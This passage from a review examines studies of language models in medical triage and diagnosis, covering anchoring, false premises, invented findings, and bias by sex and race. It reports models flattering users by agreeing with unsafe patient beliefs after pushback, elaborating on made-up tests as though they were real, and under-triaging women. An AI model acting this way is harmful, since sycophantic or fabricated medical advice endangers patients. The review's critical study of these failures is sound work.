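An opinion had no significant effect in urgent and emergency cases with only one correct triage level. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 20 of 112 such cases without an opinion and 15 of 112 with one. Ramaswamy and colleagues told the journal's referees that borderline cases are more susceptible because the model is already uncertain about them, which fits the log-odds arithmetic. The result for clear cases also calls for caution because the researchers counted only under-triage, and combining reassuring and alarming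 opinions could have hidden opposite effects.

### The same prompts on OpenEvidence

OpenEvidence, the question-answering service for clinicians, showed no anchoring on the same 960 prompts. *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) reports an odds ratio of 1.08 for the effect of an opinion, with an interval from 0.62 to 1.88. That interval lies entirely below the one for ChatGPT Health, so the two services probably differed. OpenEvidence may still be susceptible to anchoring, since an odds ratio of 1.88 would be large enough to matter.

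| | ChatGPT Health | OpenEvidence |
|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio for an added opinion | 11.7 (borderline cases) | 1.08 |
| Emergencies under-triaged | 51.6% | 12.5% |
| Non-urgent cases over-triaged | 64.8% | 68.0% |

OpenEvidence also declined to choose a level in 65 responses, all of them to prompts that gave only symptoms and described a problem suitable for home care or a routine appointment.

The comparison can't show why the two products' results differ. OpenEvidence searches the medical literature before it answers, but it may also use a different underlying model and different instructions, and the ChatGPT Health figures date from the service's first days. A friend's remark is also an odd test for a product that doctors use. They are more likely to type "the referring physician thinks this is a migraine", and a model has better reason to defer to a physician's opinion.

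### Requests that assume something false

Language models often carry out requests based on a false premise, even when they can state the correct fact in response to another prompt. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) showed this with drug names in *When helpfulness backfires*. They chose drugs with one generic name and one brand name, which the models could match almost perfectly, and wrote requests that treated the two names as different drugs with different risks.

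GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini complied with all 50 requests, and the small Llama 3 model complied with 47. The larger Llama 3 model did best, rejecting 21. A person who believed the resulting text might take both products together and double the dose.

Two changes to the prompt help explain the failure. When told that they could reject a request, GPT-4o rejected 31 of 50 and GPT-4 rejected 32. When also told to recall the relevant facts first, both rejected 47 and correctly explained that the names meant the same drug. The two models therefore had the information, but an ordinary request didn't lead them to use it. With both hints, however, the small Llama 3 model rejected 33 requests without giving the right reason, so it may simply have become more likely to refuse.

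These models are now old, and a single false request is a fairly easy test. Current systems can pass it but still give in when the user persists.

### Patients who insist

Joy and Farhan (2026), in *MedPRESS*, tested 20 model configurations on 600 scripted conversations, each about an unsafe belief such as the idea that a warning symptom can wait. The user raises the belief in the first message and then argues for it in four more.

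| Message | The user's argument | Responses that agreed with the unsafe belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Initial question | 5.9% |
| 2 | Personal experience | 58.5% |
| 3 | Friends and family | 39.0% |
| 4 | Articles, videos or posts | 73.4% |
| 5 | Direct demand for agreement | 75.7% |

The arguments always came in the same order, so we can't separate the effect of each kind of argument from the effect of the number of messages before it. The third row therefore doesn't show that friends and family are less persuasive than personal experience. Also, 46.3% of responses to the third message were noncommittal, and a noncommittal response isn't necessarily safe.

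GPT-5.4 Mini had the lowest rate of unsafe agreement, at 21.9% of its responses, but it agreed unsafely at least once in about half of its conversations. In a conversation about combining two products that contain acetaminophen, the open model GPT-OSS-120B gave safe advice three times and then agreed with the user, although its instructions warned against sycophancy.

Joy and Farhan used another language model to score the responses and counted any response that mixed safe warnings with support for the belief as unsafe. This is defensible, but it gives higher figures than counting only plainly dangerous responses would. Two people checked the scoring and mostly agreed with it, but they checked only conversations with one model.

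A patient can also steer the diagnosis without arguing, by emphasising some symptoms and playing down others. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, turned 1,273 exam questions into conversations with a simulated patient. The patient gave a balanced account in one version and favoured a wrong diagnosis throughout the other. With the biased patient, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 82.3% to 73.8%, and GPT-3.5's fell from 64.0% to 25.0%, the same as guessing among four options.

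Zuo and colleagues also report that more than a third of each model's errors matched the patient's belief, which they take as a sign of conformity. But each question has three wrong options, so random errors would match the belief a third of the time. The researchers also picked the most misleading wrong option as the belief, and that option would attract errors anyway. A fairer baseline would be how often the models chose that option after a balanced account.

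The fall in accuracy is better evidence, though it could have happened either because the models deferred to the patient or because the slanted account made the facts harder to find. A separate reasoning model that diagnosed from the same conversations recovered much of the lost accuracy, so the necessary facts were usually still in them.

### Invented findings

*Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 300 cases, each written to include one invented laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or disease. A response counted as a failure if it elaborated on the invented detail as though it were real. Failure rates ranged from 50% to 82% across models and settings.

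Setting the temperature to 0 made no significant difference, which is unsurprising because the software then always selects the most probable continuation, even if that continuation explains what the invented test means. A prompt designed to discourage fabrication lowered the average rate from 66% to 44% and GPT-4o's from 53% to 23%.

The test measures whether a model accepts a made-up detail, but not how often this changes the diagnosis or treatment. A model could explain a nonexistent blood test and still send the patient to the right department. But a clinician who has mistyped the name of a real test would want to know, and a fluent explanation hides the mistake.

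False content that looks like ordinary medical writing may be especially hard for models to detect. HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* describes a later study from Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, in which researchers inserted one false recommendation into real discharge notes. Eyal Klang, who worked on both studies, concluded that how a claim is written affects the models more than whether it is correct.

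### Irrelevant facts in psychiatric risk scores

A prompt can also contain true facts that have no bearing on the question. Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026), in *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, asked four models to score the risk that a psychiatric patient would need to go to hospital. They invented 50 patients with 15 basic features each, such as diagnosis, sleep and a depression score. They then added irrelevant facts in batches of five, up to a total of 50, including eye colour, favourite season and whether the patient liked chocolate. They used four styles of instruction and ran every combination five times.

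For each patient, the researchers averaged the five scores and calculated the absolute difference between this average and the average without added facts. The first five facts produced the largest change, and the researchers concluded that even a little irrelevant information can make a model unreliable.

Part of that first jump must be noise. The starting point has a distance of zero from itself by definition, while any new set of runs will differ from it at least slightly. Even if the added facts had no effect, two averages of five runs would differ by about half the standard deviation between single runs. The researchers could have measured this noise by running the original profiles another five times and comparing the two sets.

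Their other test avoids this problem by checking whether the distance kept growing as they added facts. At the stricter threshold they had chosen to allow for multiple tests, the growth was significant in 8 of the 16 combinations of model and instruction: all four for GPT-4o mini, three for Llama 3.3, one for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The abstract's statement that the effect was significant for all models and prompts is therefore too strong.

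Some of the added facts aren't clearly irrelevant either. The list includes exercise and relationship status, which a psychiatrist might reasonably ask about. Chocolate and eye colour make a better test, but the researchers drew each batch at random from the whole list.

The models' explanations were stranger than their scores. One response lowered the risk by 0.5 because the patient was bilingual, and another raised it by 0.5 because the patient had a driver's licence, which it described as a possible barrier to care. The weights were inconsistent from patient to patient. As an earlier section explained, the reasons a model lists may not reflect what changed the score. Two of the instructions also required the contributions to add up exactly, which encourages a model to assign a number to everything.

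### Text that overrides an X-ray

The text that accompanies an image can mislead a model that reads both. Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, gave models 1,000 chest X-rays with clinical text and asked whether each X-ray was normal or abnormal. They then swapped in either the text or the image from a patient with the opposite result.

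| What the model received | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | LLaVA 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching image and text | 83% | 83% | 78% |
| Text only | 83% | 83% | 78% |
| Image only | 67% | 68% | 50% |
| Correct text, opposite image | 82% | 82% | 78% |
| Correct image, opposite text | 18% | 17% | 20% |

The scores in the last row are close to 100% minus those in the second. A model that gets 83% right from the text alone, and doesn't use the image, should get 17% right when the text supports the opposite answer. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 18% and 17%, so the image had almost no influence on their answers when text was available, even though both models could extract some information from it.

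Relying on the text made some sense, because for these models it was the better guide. A doctor who reads X-rays poorly might also trust the written record, but could notice that the record and the image disagree and ask whether somebody had mixed up two patients. It would be dangerous for a model to miss such a mismatch. The experiment can't show whether these models would have pointed it out, because they had to answer "normal" or "abnormal".

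Irrelevant text reduced the strongest models' accuracy far less. Restrepo and colleagues added up to five unrelated reports, such as one on a knee X-ray or a brain scan. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 86% to 84% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 86% to 85%, while LLaVA 1.5's fell from 79% to 66%. Frontier models are evidently much better at ignoring a report about the wrong body part than one about the wrong patient, which looks relevant.

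### When the added content is evidence

Telling models to ignore everything except symptoms and test results would make them worse. In *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology*, accurate clinical context reduced how often models described findings that weren't in the image, from 1,026 of 1,260 readings (81%) to 849 of 1,260 (67%), though both rates are far too high.

Relatives often know things that the patient can't report. "He didn't recognise me this morning" describes new confusion, which is enough for level 2 on the Emergency Severity Index. "He's fine, he always gets like this" is mostly a judgement, although it contains a claim about his history that a nurse could check. A colleague's diagnosis can also range from one confirmed by a scan to a guess. A good model would weigh these statements differently and ask what the vague ones are based on.

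The weight an opinion deserves depends on how often people express it when the patient is seriously ill compared with when the patient is not. Suppose friends say "it's nothing serious" in 30% of emergencies and 60% of other cases. The remark is half as likely in an emergency, so it should halve the odds of one. A 50% chance of an emergency should fall to 33%, and a 97% chance to 94%. A model overreacts if it lowers its estimate much further, and ignores evidence if it doesn't lower it at all. Researchers would have to measure the real rates before using this test.

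Most of the experiments above can't distinguish the two, because they include only wrong opinions. A model that is right in 70% of cases on its own might work with doctors who are right in 85%. If it always copied the doctor, it would score 85% in practice and 0% in a test where the doctor is always wrong. If it ignored the doctor, it would score 70% in both, and the test would make it look much safer.

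Researchers can avoid overestimating the harm caused by models agreeing with users if they test correct opinions as well as incorrect ones. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) cites an evaluation on mathematics and medical advice in which 58% of responses changed to agree with the user, but only 15% were regressive, meaning that the model gave up a correct answer for a wrong one.

### Testing for changes that no evidence justifies

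Another approach is to look for changes in a model's answers that would be unreasonable however reliable the patient is. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) did this with nine models and 1,391 cases. Each model listed its five most likely diagnoses, and then a simulated patient stated the same belief three times in different words, without adding any symptoms.

The belief could be the correct diagnosis, a plausible wrong one, an unrelated disease, a problem in an unrelated organ, or a disease the researchers had made up. Two control patients suggested no diagnosis; one asked a neutral question, and the other only expressed doubt. A model that weighs evidence sensibly might sometimes shift towards a plausible suggestion, but it should never adopt an invented disease, and doubt alone shouldn't change its answer much.

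| Model | Changed its leading diagnosis after a plausible wrong belief | Adopted the invented disease |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.5% | 2.8% |
| MedGemma 27B | 48.3% | 26.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 79.2% | 50.0% |

Eight of the nine models kept their diagnosis more often when the patient's belief was less plausible, so plausibility seems to affect their answers. But four of the open models adopted the invented disease more often than a real, unrelated one.

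Doubt alone changed the leading diagnosis in 65.0% of conversations on average, more often than three of the four kinds of patient who named a disease did. Even GPT-5.6 Luna, which rarely adopted the patient's belief, often moved to a third diagnosis that nobody had suggested. Counting only agreement with the patient would miss these changes.

Manoranjan and colleagues treat every move towards the patient's belief as sycophancy because the patient adds no clinical information. This is doubtful for the most persuasive patient, who claimed to have a rare case and a long history of dismissal by doctors. Models adopted that patient's belief in 43.0% of conversations, compared with 12.6% to 21.9% for the other patients. Years of unsuccessful consultations are a reason to consider less common diagnoses, although they are weak evidence for any particular one and no evidence for a disease that doesn't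 exist.

Some of the changes may also have done no harm. More than half of the cases came from a difficult collection in which OpenAI's o3 model had diagnosed only 51.1% of cases correctly, so a model that dropped its first answer was often dropping a wrong one. The damage is clearer in the easier exam cases, where accuracy fell by between 11 and 32 percentage points after the patient stated a plausible but wrong belief, and by about 12 for Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Every patient in that comparison was wrong, so it can't show whether the same models might gain enough from patients who are right to offset these losses.

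## Stated race, sex and other patient identities

The simplest way to test a model for bias is to indicate the patient's identity in the prompt with a label ("a 45-year-old Black woman"), a pronoun or a first name. Some researchers report large differences between groups in every model they tried, while others found differences too small to distinguish from chance.

### The first tests

In one of the best-known early tests, Omiye and colleagues in 2023 asked four commercial models nine questions about debunked racial beliefs in medicine, five times each. According to Young and Matthews, who summarise the study in their pain audit, every model repeated such beliefs at least some of the time, and the answers varied between repetitions. Two doctors asking the same question could therefore have received different answers, one correct and one false.

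Zack and colleagues tested GPT-4 on four tasks: writing teaching cases, diagnosing, drawing up care plans and judging patients. Young and Matthews cite this work in *EQUITRIAGE* as evidence of racial and gender bias in all four. The teaching cases were stereotyped and didn't reflect the real mix of people who have each condition, the same kind of error that OLMo made with sarcoidosis.

Q-Pain, a set of pain cases published in 2021, revealed differences by race and gender in how GPT-2 and GPT-3 treated patients' pain. A few years later, a group led by Cameron Young (no connection with Young and Matthews's work) rewrote 40 real cases for every combination of race and sex, and neither race nor sex affected the pain ratings or opioid recommendations of GPT-4 or Gemini. The results suggest progress, but the group didn't report how large a difference its test could have missed.

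### Labels on emergency cases

The largest of these studies, from Mount Sinai, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. Researchers gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). Half the cases came from real patients. The study used two baselines, one from physicians and one from each model's answers to the same cases without an identity label, according to Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025).

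The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental-health assessment more often for patients labelled as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+. They recommended CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and were more likely to recommend no further tests for low-income patients. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models recommended mental-health assessment for LGBTQIA+ groups about six to seven times as often as for other groups, and that the main differences remained after correction for multiple comparisons.

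An earlier version of the study, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), gives more detail about the size of the effects. It used 500 invented cases and 23 labels, and nine models answered four questions about each case. The table shows how many models gave significantly different answers for at least one group. It also gives one of the larger differences between a model's answers for a group and its answers to unlabelled cases.

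| Question | Models with a significant difference | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Is the patient urgent? | 2 of 9 | Llama 3.1 70B: 2.7% higher score for Black patients |
| How much testing? | 4 of 9 | Qwen 2 72B: 7.4% higher for high-income patients |
| Home, observation, ward or intensive care? | 7 of 9 | Phi-3.5 mini: 13.6% higher for unhoused patients |
| Is a mental-health assessment needed? | 9 of 9 | GPT-4o: 73.3% higher for unhoused patients |

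These percentages compare average scores and aren't percentage points. Llama's 2.7%, for example, corresponds to a score difference of 0.050, or five more urgent ratings per hundred patients on a yes-or-no question.

The effect of race on urgency was smaller still when the researchers combined all nine models. Scores for Black, Native American, unhoused and transgender patients were 0.015 to 0.018 higher than for unlabelled patients, or fewer than two extra urgent ratings per hundred. Even that difference is uncertain, because testing 23 labels on nine models meant 207 comparisons for urgency alone. About ten of these would look significant by chance, and the early version did not correct for this.

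The differences in mental-health referral are far too large to be due to chance. Some may reflect real rates of illness, since depression is more common among homeless and transgender people than in the general population. The models were also asked only whether an assessment was indicated, with no penalty for saying yes. But the cases were ordinary emergencies such as chest and abdominal pain. A doctor who learns that a patient with appendicitis is bisexual has no reason to call a psychiatrist, and a team that starts looking for a psychological cause may be slower to find the physical one.

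Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) later repeated the test with GPT-5 in *New Model, Old Risks?*, using 500 cases and 32 labels. They found no improvement over GPT-4o and apparently worse results on several measures. Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, tested 12 models on 100 cases of dizziness and ran every combination ten times. They again found the largest differences in mental-health referral.

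### Swapping a patient's sex in triage

For *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews built 9,346 cases from triage records at a Boston emergency department and gave each patient an invented first name that matched the recorded race and sex. They then wrote a second version of each case with the other sex and a new name to match. Five models, run at temperature 0, assigned every version a level on the Emergency Severity Index.

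The five models changed their answers in 9.9% to 43.8% of pairs. Young and Matthews concluded that all five were sensitive to the patient's sex, because every rate exceeded their 5% allowance for chance. They measured the noise floor of only one model, Gemini-3-Flash (0.4%), and ran that check through a different hosting company from the main test.

As a possible remedy, Young and Matthews also removed the name, age and sex from every case. The two versions of each pair then had the same text, so any difference between the answers was noise. This provides a rough noise floor for all five models. The last column of the table below is calculated from the study's flip rates and ratios.

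| Model | Flip rate | Flip rate with name, age and sex removed | Times the woman was rated less urgent, for each time the man was | Net disadvantage to women, per 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 | 4.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 | 0.5 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 | −0.5 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 | −1.8 |

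DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron changed their answers about as often between identical cases as between cases that differed in sex, or more often. Their flip rates are therefore not evidence that the patient's sex affects their answers. The comparison is imperfect because a case without an age may be harder to judge. Nemotron's 63.5% is also so high for temperature 0 that the host may have run the model incorrectly. Still, only Gemini and GPT-4.1-Nano clearly changed their answers more often when the patient's sex changed than when the case stayed the same.

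The direction of the changes is better evidence of bias than the flip rate. DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent 2.15 times as often as it rated the man as less urgent (95% interval 1.90 to 2.44). Without the identity details, the ratio was 1.00. DeepSeek is therefore biased against women in this test, even though its flip rate is almost entirely noise. A shift of 4.4 percentage points would raise the flip rate by only about 0.2 points, by the formula given earlier for yes-or-no decisions.

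Gemini also under-triaged women, and the interval for its ratio (1.19 to 1.52) excludes an even split, while the intervals for GPT-4.1-Nano and Mistral do not. Nemotron's net disadvantage to men is about as large as Gemini's to women, despite a nearly even ratio of 0.92, because so many of its answers changed.

Young and Matthews describe their effects as much larger than those in a French study of more than 150,000 emergency admissions, in which patients received a less urgent score about 2.1% more often when presented as women, but they are comparing a ratio among changed answers with a difference among all patients. If the French figure is in percentage points, it falls between Gemini's 1.7 and DeepSeek's 4.4, so the effects are much closer in size than that comparison suggests.

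The bias was strongest for chest pain. DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent in 91 of these pairs and the man in 10, and Gemini's ratio was 4.83 to 1. A patient with a possible heart attack belongs in level 2 whatever their sex, so the difference isn't justified by the fact that men tend to have heart attacks at younger ages. Women's risk also gets closer to men's as they age, so a bias based on real risks should shrink with age. Gemini's ratio for all complaints combined instead rose from 0.91 among patients aged 18 to 44 to 2.13 among those aged 65 and over. Young and Matthews cite the reverse pattern in human care, where younger women had the largest excess of deaths after heart attacks.

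These results don't measure harm to patients. The cases left out much of what a triage nurse sees, such as how hard the patient is breathing, and no model matched the nurses' triage levels in more than 44.3% of cases.

### The name and the word for sex

The main test changed both the patient's name and the word "female" or "male". To find out which mattered, Young and Matthews changed them separately for the two models that under-triaged women.

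For DeepSeek, changing only the stated sex and the pronouns gave a ratio of 1.57, compared with 2.15 for the full swap, which also changed the name. The stated sex is therefore enough to cause some of the bias. Replacing the name with another of the same sex and race, such as Keisha with Aaliyah, gave 1.02, but this doesn't test the effect of a name's gender. The extra bias in the full swap may come from the name, or the stated sex may have had a weaker effect on its own because the text contradicted itself, as in "Keisha, 59-year-old male".

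Gemini's ratio was 1.00 when only the stated sex changed, 0.82 when only the name changed and 1.34 when both changed. Young and Matthews infer that its bias appears only when a name and a stated sex act together. This is doubtful because changing one detail altered 18.5% to 19.2% of Gemini's answers, while changing both altered only 11.7%.

A more mundane explanation is that Young and Matthews changed hosts. They ran Gemini's single-detail tests through one company and compared the results with original answers obtained through another. If the two hosts gave different answers to the same prompt, every single-detail test would have extra flips, even if the details had no effect. Young and Matthews mention this limitation, but their 0.4% noise floor can't rule out the problem because they measured that floor within one host. The DeepSeek tests are more trustworthy because they all used the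 same host.

### The 2026 pain audit

Young and Matthews then audited pain treatment and found hardly any bias. Between 5 and 7 November 2026, they collected answers from 17 models, some at more than one reasoning setting, for a total of 24 configurations. They used six acute-pain cases of their own and the 50 main cases from Q-Pain, which a clinician had written. Each patient was a Black, white, Hispanic or Asian man or woman, identified by a label or a first name. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided about opioids, and the researchers compared the answers for each identity with those for the white man.

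In a pilot of the original cases, four models repeated the patient's own pain rating in 61% to 100% of their responses when the text included it. An audit with such cases would find no bias in pain ratings, because the models were copying the number rather than assessing the pain. So the researchers replaced the rating with descriptions of behaviour, such as pacing the room or guarding a leg.

Of 1,386 comparisons, 25 had a p-value below 0.05, and none remained significant after correction across the whole study. Changing the patient's identity altered an answer more often than repeating the same prompt did, but only by a median of half a percentage point.

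This null result is strong for pain ratings. The largest average difference on the Q-Pain cases was 0.17 points, and an equivalence test showed that every difference was within about a quarter of a point. Patients with chronic pain generally notice a meaningful improvement only after a change of about two points.

The evidence on opioids is weaker. For each margin, in percentage points, the table shows the number of the 238 Q-Pain comparisons in which the researchers could rule out a larger difference.

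| Decision | Within 5 points | Within 10 points | Margin that covers all 238 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer an opioid | 170 | 229 | 16.3 |
| Choose the high dose | 118 | 222 | 15.7 |

On the researchers' own six cases, differences of about 20 points remained possible. For some configurations, this audit can't rule out that a model offered opioids to Black patients 10 points less often, a difference a hospital would surely want to know about.

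The Q-Pain cases also left little room for bias to appear. In all 50 cases, the clinician's reference answer was to offer the opioid at the low dose. Nine of the 17 configurations tested on these cases offered it to the white man at least 95% of the time. Less clear-cut cases might have revealed larger differences. Because withholding the drug was never the right answer, the cases can't show whether a model gives opioids too freely to one group.

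Six differences did remain significant after a narrower correction within a single configuration, and in all six the Black patient got the higher pain rating or more opioids. The largest was in DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning on, which offered opioids to Black men 10.3 percentage points more often than to white men. All six appeared with labels rather than names.

The choice of dose varied far more between configurations than between patients. Gemma 3 12B gave the white man the high dose in 6% of responses, and Llama 3.2 3B did in 93%. The same Gemma model chose the high dose about 25 percentage points more often through a commercial host than in compressed form on the researchers' own computer. In these cases, a patient's dose would depend more on which system the hospital had installed than on the patient's race or sex. A small bias can still be harmful because it keeps falling on the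 same people, whereas a system that overprescribes does so for everyone at that hospital.

### Different questions about different groups

A review cited in *EQUITRIAGE* covered 24 studies of bias in medical language models. Of the studies that examined gender bias, 93.7% reported it, as did 90.9% of those that examined racial bias. These percentages leave out most of the disagreement among the studies, because a study can report bias regardless of which group fares worse or how small the difference is.

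Much of the conflict between the large audits comes from differences in the clinical questions and patient groups they covered. In the early version of the Mount Sinai study, only two of the nine models showed significant differences in urgency, but all nine showed them in mental-health referral. The models, cases and labels were the same for both questions, so neither the age of the models nor the kind of cue can explain that contrast. The pain audit didn't cover mental health or include unhoused, transgender or high-income patients, so it didn't test the combinations that had produced the biggest effects.

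Both studies tested race and found fairly similar results. The Mount Sinai models rated Black patients as slightly more urgent than unlabelled ones. Most configurations in the pain audit rated Black patients' pain slightly higher than white patients', by a median of 0.03 points when race was given as a label. Neither study found the pattern seen in human doctors, who have given Black patients less pain relief.

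A third study may support this. AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, describes a test of ten models on 1,000 pain cases that produced 3.4 million responses. The models recommended more or stronger opioids for Black, unhoused and LGBTQIA+ patients, and also rated these groups as more likely to become addicted. If the newsletter's account is right, this much larger study found a difference in the same direction as the few that survived correction in the pain audit. It would also show that more treatment isn't always better care, since a higher predicted risk of addiction is a reason to be more cautious with opioids.

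The results on sex are harder to reconcile. DeepSeek's and Gemini's bias against women was most lopsided for chest pain, which medical writing has long associated with men, but DeepSeek also rated the woman as less urgent more than twice as often as the man for abdominal pain and for other kinds of pain. The type of complaint therefore can't fully explain why the pain audit found no consistent difference between women and men. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of three Chinese models, reports that a version of Qwen suggested women needed less pain medication, but the pain audit tested several versions of Qwen and found no such difference.

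### Statistical power

The pain audit had only 50 clinician-written cases, so it could easily have missed differences of the size that *EQUITRIAGE* found. With McNemar's test, an auditor would need roughly 500 different cases for an 80% chance of detecting a bias like DeepSeek's, and about 3,200 for one like Gemini's. *EQUITRIAGE* had 9,346 pairs.

The null result for opioids is therefore compatible with a bias as large as DeepSeek's. The null result for pain ratings is harder to dismiss, because an average of ratings on an 11-point scale is more precise than a count of yes-or-no decisions. The ChatGPT Health test found no significant effect of race or sex, but it used only 30 scenarios, so its result, like the one for opioids, is too imprecise to be conclusive.

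### Noise that looks like bias

Two smaller studies from 2026 show how random variation can be mistaken for an effect of identity. Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, put a phrase such as "a 45-year-old Black male presents with" in front of 150 exam questions. Across six models, 20.3% of answers differed from the same model's answers to the original questions.

The study ran the models at a temperature of 0.7 and didn't report how often an answer changed when the same prompt was repeated. Some of the 20.3% must be noise, possibly most of it. The phrase also made some questions nonsensical. In one, a 45-year-old white man "presents with a 25-year-old woman", although the woman is the patient. Her double vision got a different diagnosis under four of the six phrases, including the one about a white man.

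Purkayastha and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call their method a stress test. Their figures are also hard to reconcile, because the change rates they list for the six models average 36%, well above the overall rate of 20.3%. The study shows that a clumsy addition to a prompt can change the answer, but it provides little evidence about the effect of race or sex.

For *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues, 2026), clinicians wrote 50 cases in which the patient's sex should not affect the initial diagnosis. Four models each listed the five most likely diagnoses ten times for a male and a female version of every case, and the researchers combined each set of ten lists into one. At a temperature of 0.5, the male and female lists named different diagnoses in 58% to 78% of cases.

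The researchers didn't compare two lists of diagnoses for the same sex, so they had no baseline for telling how many of the differences are related to sex. Many are probably noise, because the lists overlapped less as the temperature rose. In GPT-4o mini, the lists shared 76% of their diagnoses at a temperature of 0.2 and only 50% at 1.0.

Noise can't explain every positive result. The Mount Sinai study compared averages over hundreds of cases, in which random changes largely cancel out, and the later study of dizziness ran every prompt ten times. Noise also can't explain the direction of DeepSeek's errors in *EQUITRIAGE*, because it would disadvantage men as often as women.

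### Labels, names and patients without a label

The audits also used different baselines. *EQUITRIAGE* and the pain audit compared one identity with another, while the Mount Sinai study compared labelled patients with unlabelled ones. Adding any label makes a prompt longer and may suggest to the model that the label matters, since a doctor would rarely mention a patient's sexuality in a note about a sprained wrist. This could have inflated all the differences from the baseline, but it can't explain why high-income patients got more scans and low-income patients fewer, because both had a label.

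A patient without a label isn't necessarily neutral either. Tsintsiper and colleagues removed every reference to sex from their cases and made the models guess. GPT-4o mini guessed "female" 70% of the time and Gemini 2.0 Flash 36%. All four models guessed "male" for every run in cardiology and "female" for every run in psychiatry. (Fifty cases spread over 44 specialties means only one or two cases for most of them, so this may reflect particular cases more than whole specialties.)

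When the researchers let the models decline to guess a patient's sex, GPT-4o mini always declined and the others declined 58% to 84% of the time. Forced guesses therefore exaggerate how readily models assign a sex. But if a model treats an unlabelled heart patient somewhat like a man, adding "man" will change its answers little, and a study that uses unlabelled cases as its baseline will find an effect only when "woman" is added.

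Names are a weaker test than labels. The pain audit found no reliable difference when it used names, but the models may often have failed to connect the names with a race, as GPT-5.2 did in the experiment by Tonneau and colleagues. Young and Matthews suggest that labels produced slightly higher pain ratings for Black patients because developers train models to be careful when a patient's race is stated. They didn't test this, and it wouldn't explain why DeepSeek-V3.1 disadvantaged women when their sex was stated.

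### Older and newer models

Pain studies suggest that bias has faded as models have improved. GPT-3 treated groups differently, GPT-4 apparently didn't, and the 2026 audit found almost no difference. Young and Matthews think training on human approval has probably removed the most direct forms of this bias, at least in short tasks with simple answers.

Other evidence fits this poorly. GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4o on the Mount Sinai test. Gemini-3-Flash under-triaged women, while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no reliable differences in the pain audit. Some of the equal treatment in the pain audit also has little to do with fairness. In each of the audit's six cases, Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from 2024, gave every patient the same pain rating on every run, so its ratings could hardly have shown a bias.

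Young and Matthews's two audits had no models in common, so any difference between their results could come from the task, the models or both. Running DeepSeek-V3.1 on the pain cases and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on the chest-pain cases would help show whether the task or the model matters more.

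## Writing style, social history and stigmatising language

Insurance status, as the first section explained, can lead a model to treat racial groups differently without any mention of race. Spelling mistakes or a doctor's remark that the patient "claims" to be in pain can do the same if they turn up more often in one group's messages and records than in another's. When such a detail has the same effect on everyone, the size of the gap is easy to work out:

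gap between groups = effect of the detail × difference in how common it is

Suppose the word "noncompliant" lowers the chance of an urgent triage level by 10 percentage points, and clinicians use it for 30% of the patients in one group and 10% in the other. The groups' average chances of an urgent level then differ by 10 × 0.2, or 2 points, although the chance is a full 10 points lower for each patient whose note contains the word, in either group. An audit that changes only the patient's stated race would not detect this gap, because the word stays in the note.

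Most researchers have measured only how a detail in a message or note affects a model's output. How common that detail is in each patient group depends on who writes the messages and notes at a particular hospital, so the same model could produce a racial gap in one city and none in another.

### Typing errors and tone in patients' messages

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages in nine ways and checked whether this changed the advice given by four models: GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and Palmyra-Med, a medical model. The messages came from 61 invented cancer patients and 147 people who had posted health questions on Reddit. The researchers left out conditions specific to one sex.

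Simple code made five of the changes. It inserted random letters, added stray spaces and line breaks, put the text in capitals or lower case, or turned full stops into exclamation marks. The smaller Llama model made the other four by rewriting the message. It swapped the patient's gender, removed it, or made the patient sound unsure ("I think I've developed a rash") or dramatic ("Oh god, I've developed a rash").

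Each model answered every message three times. The smaller Llama then recorded whether each answer told the patient to manage at home, see a clinician, or have a test or referral. The researchers also re-ran the original messages to measure how often the advice changed without any change to the wording. They subtracted that rate from the figures below, which are in percentage points.

| Change to the message | Self-management advice changed, either way | Changed towards self-management | Changed away from seeing a clinician |
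|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic tone | 12.9 | 6.5 | 3.8 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
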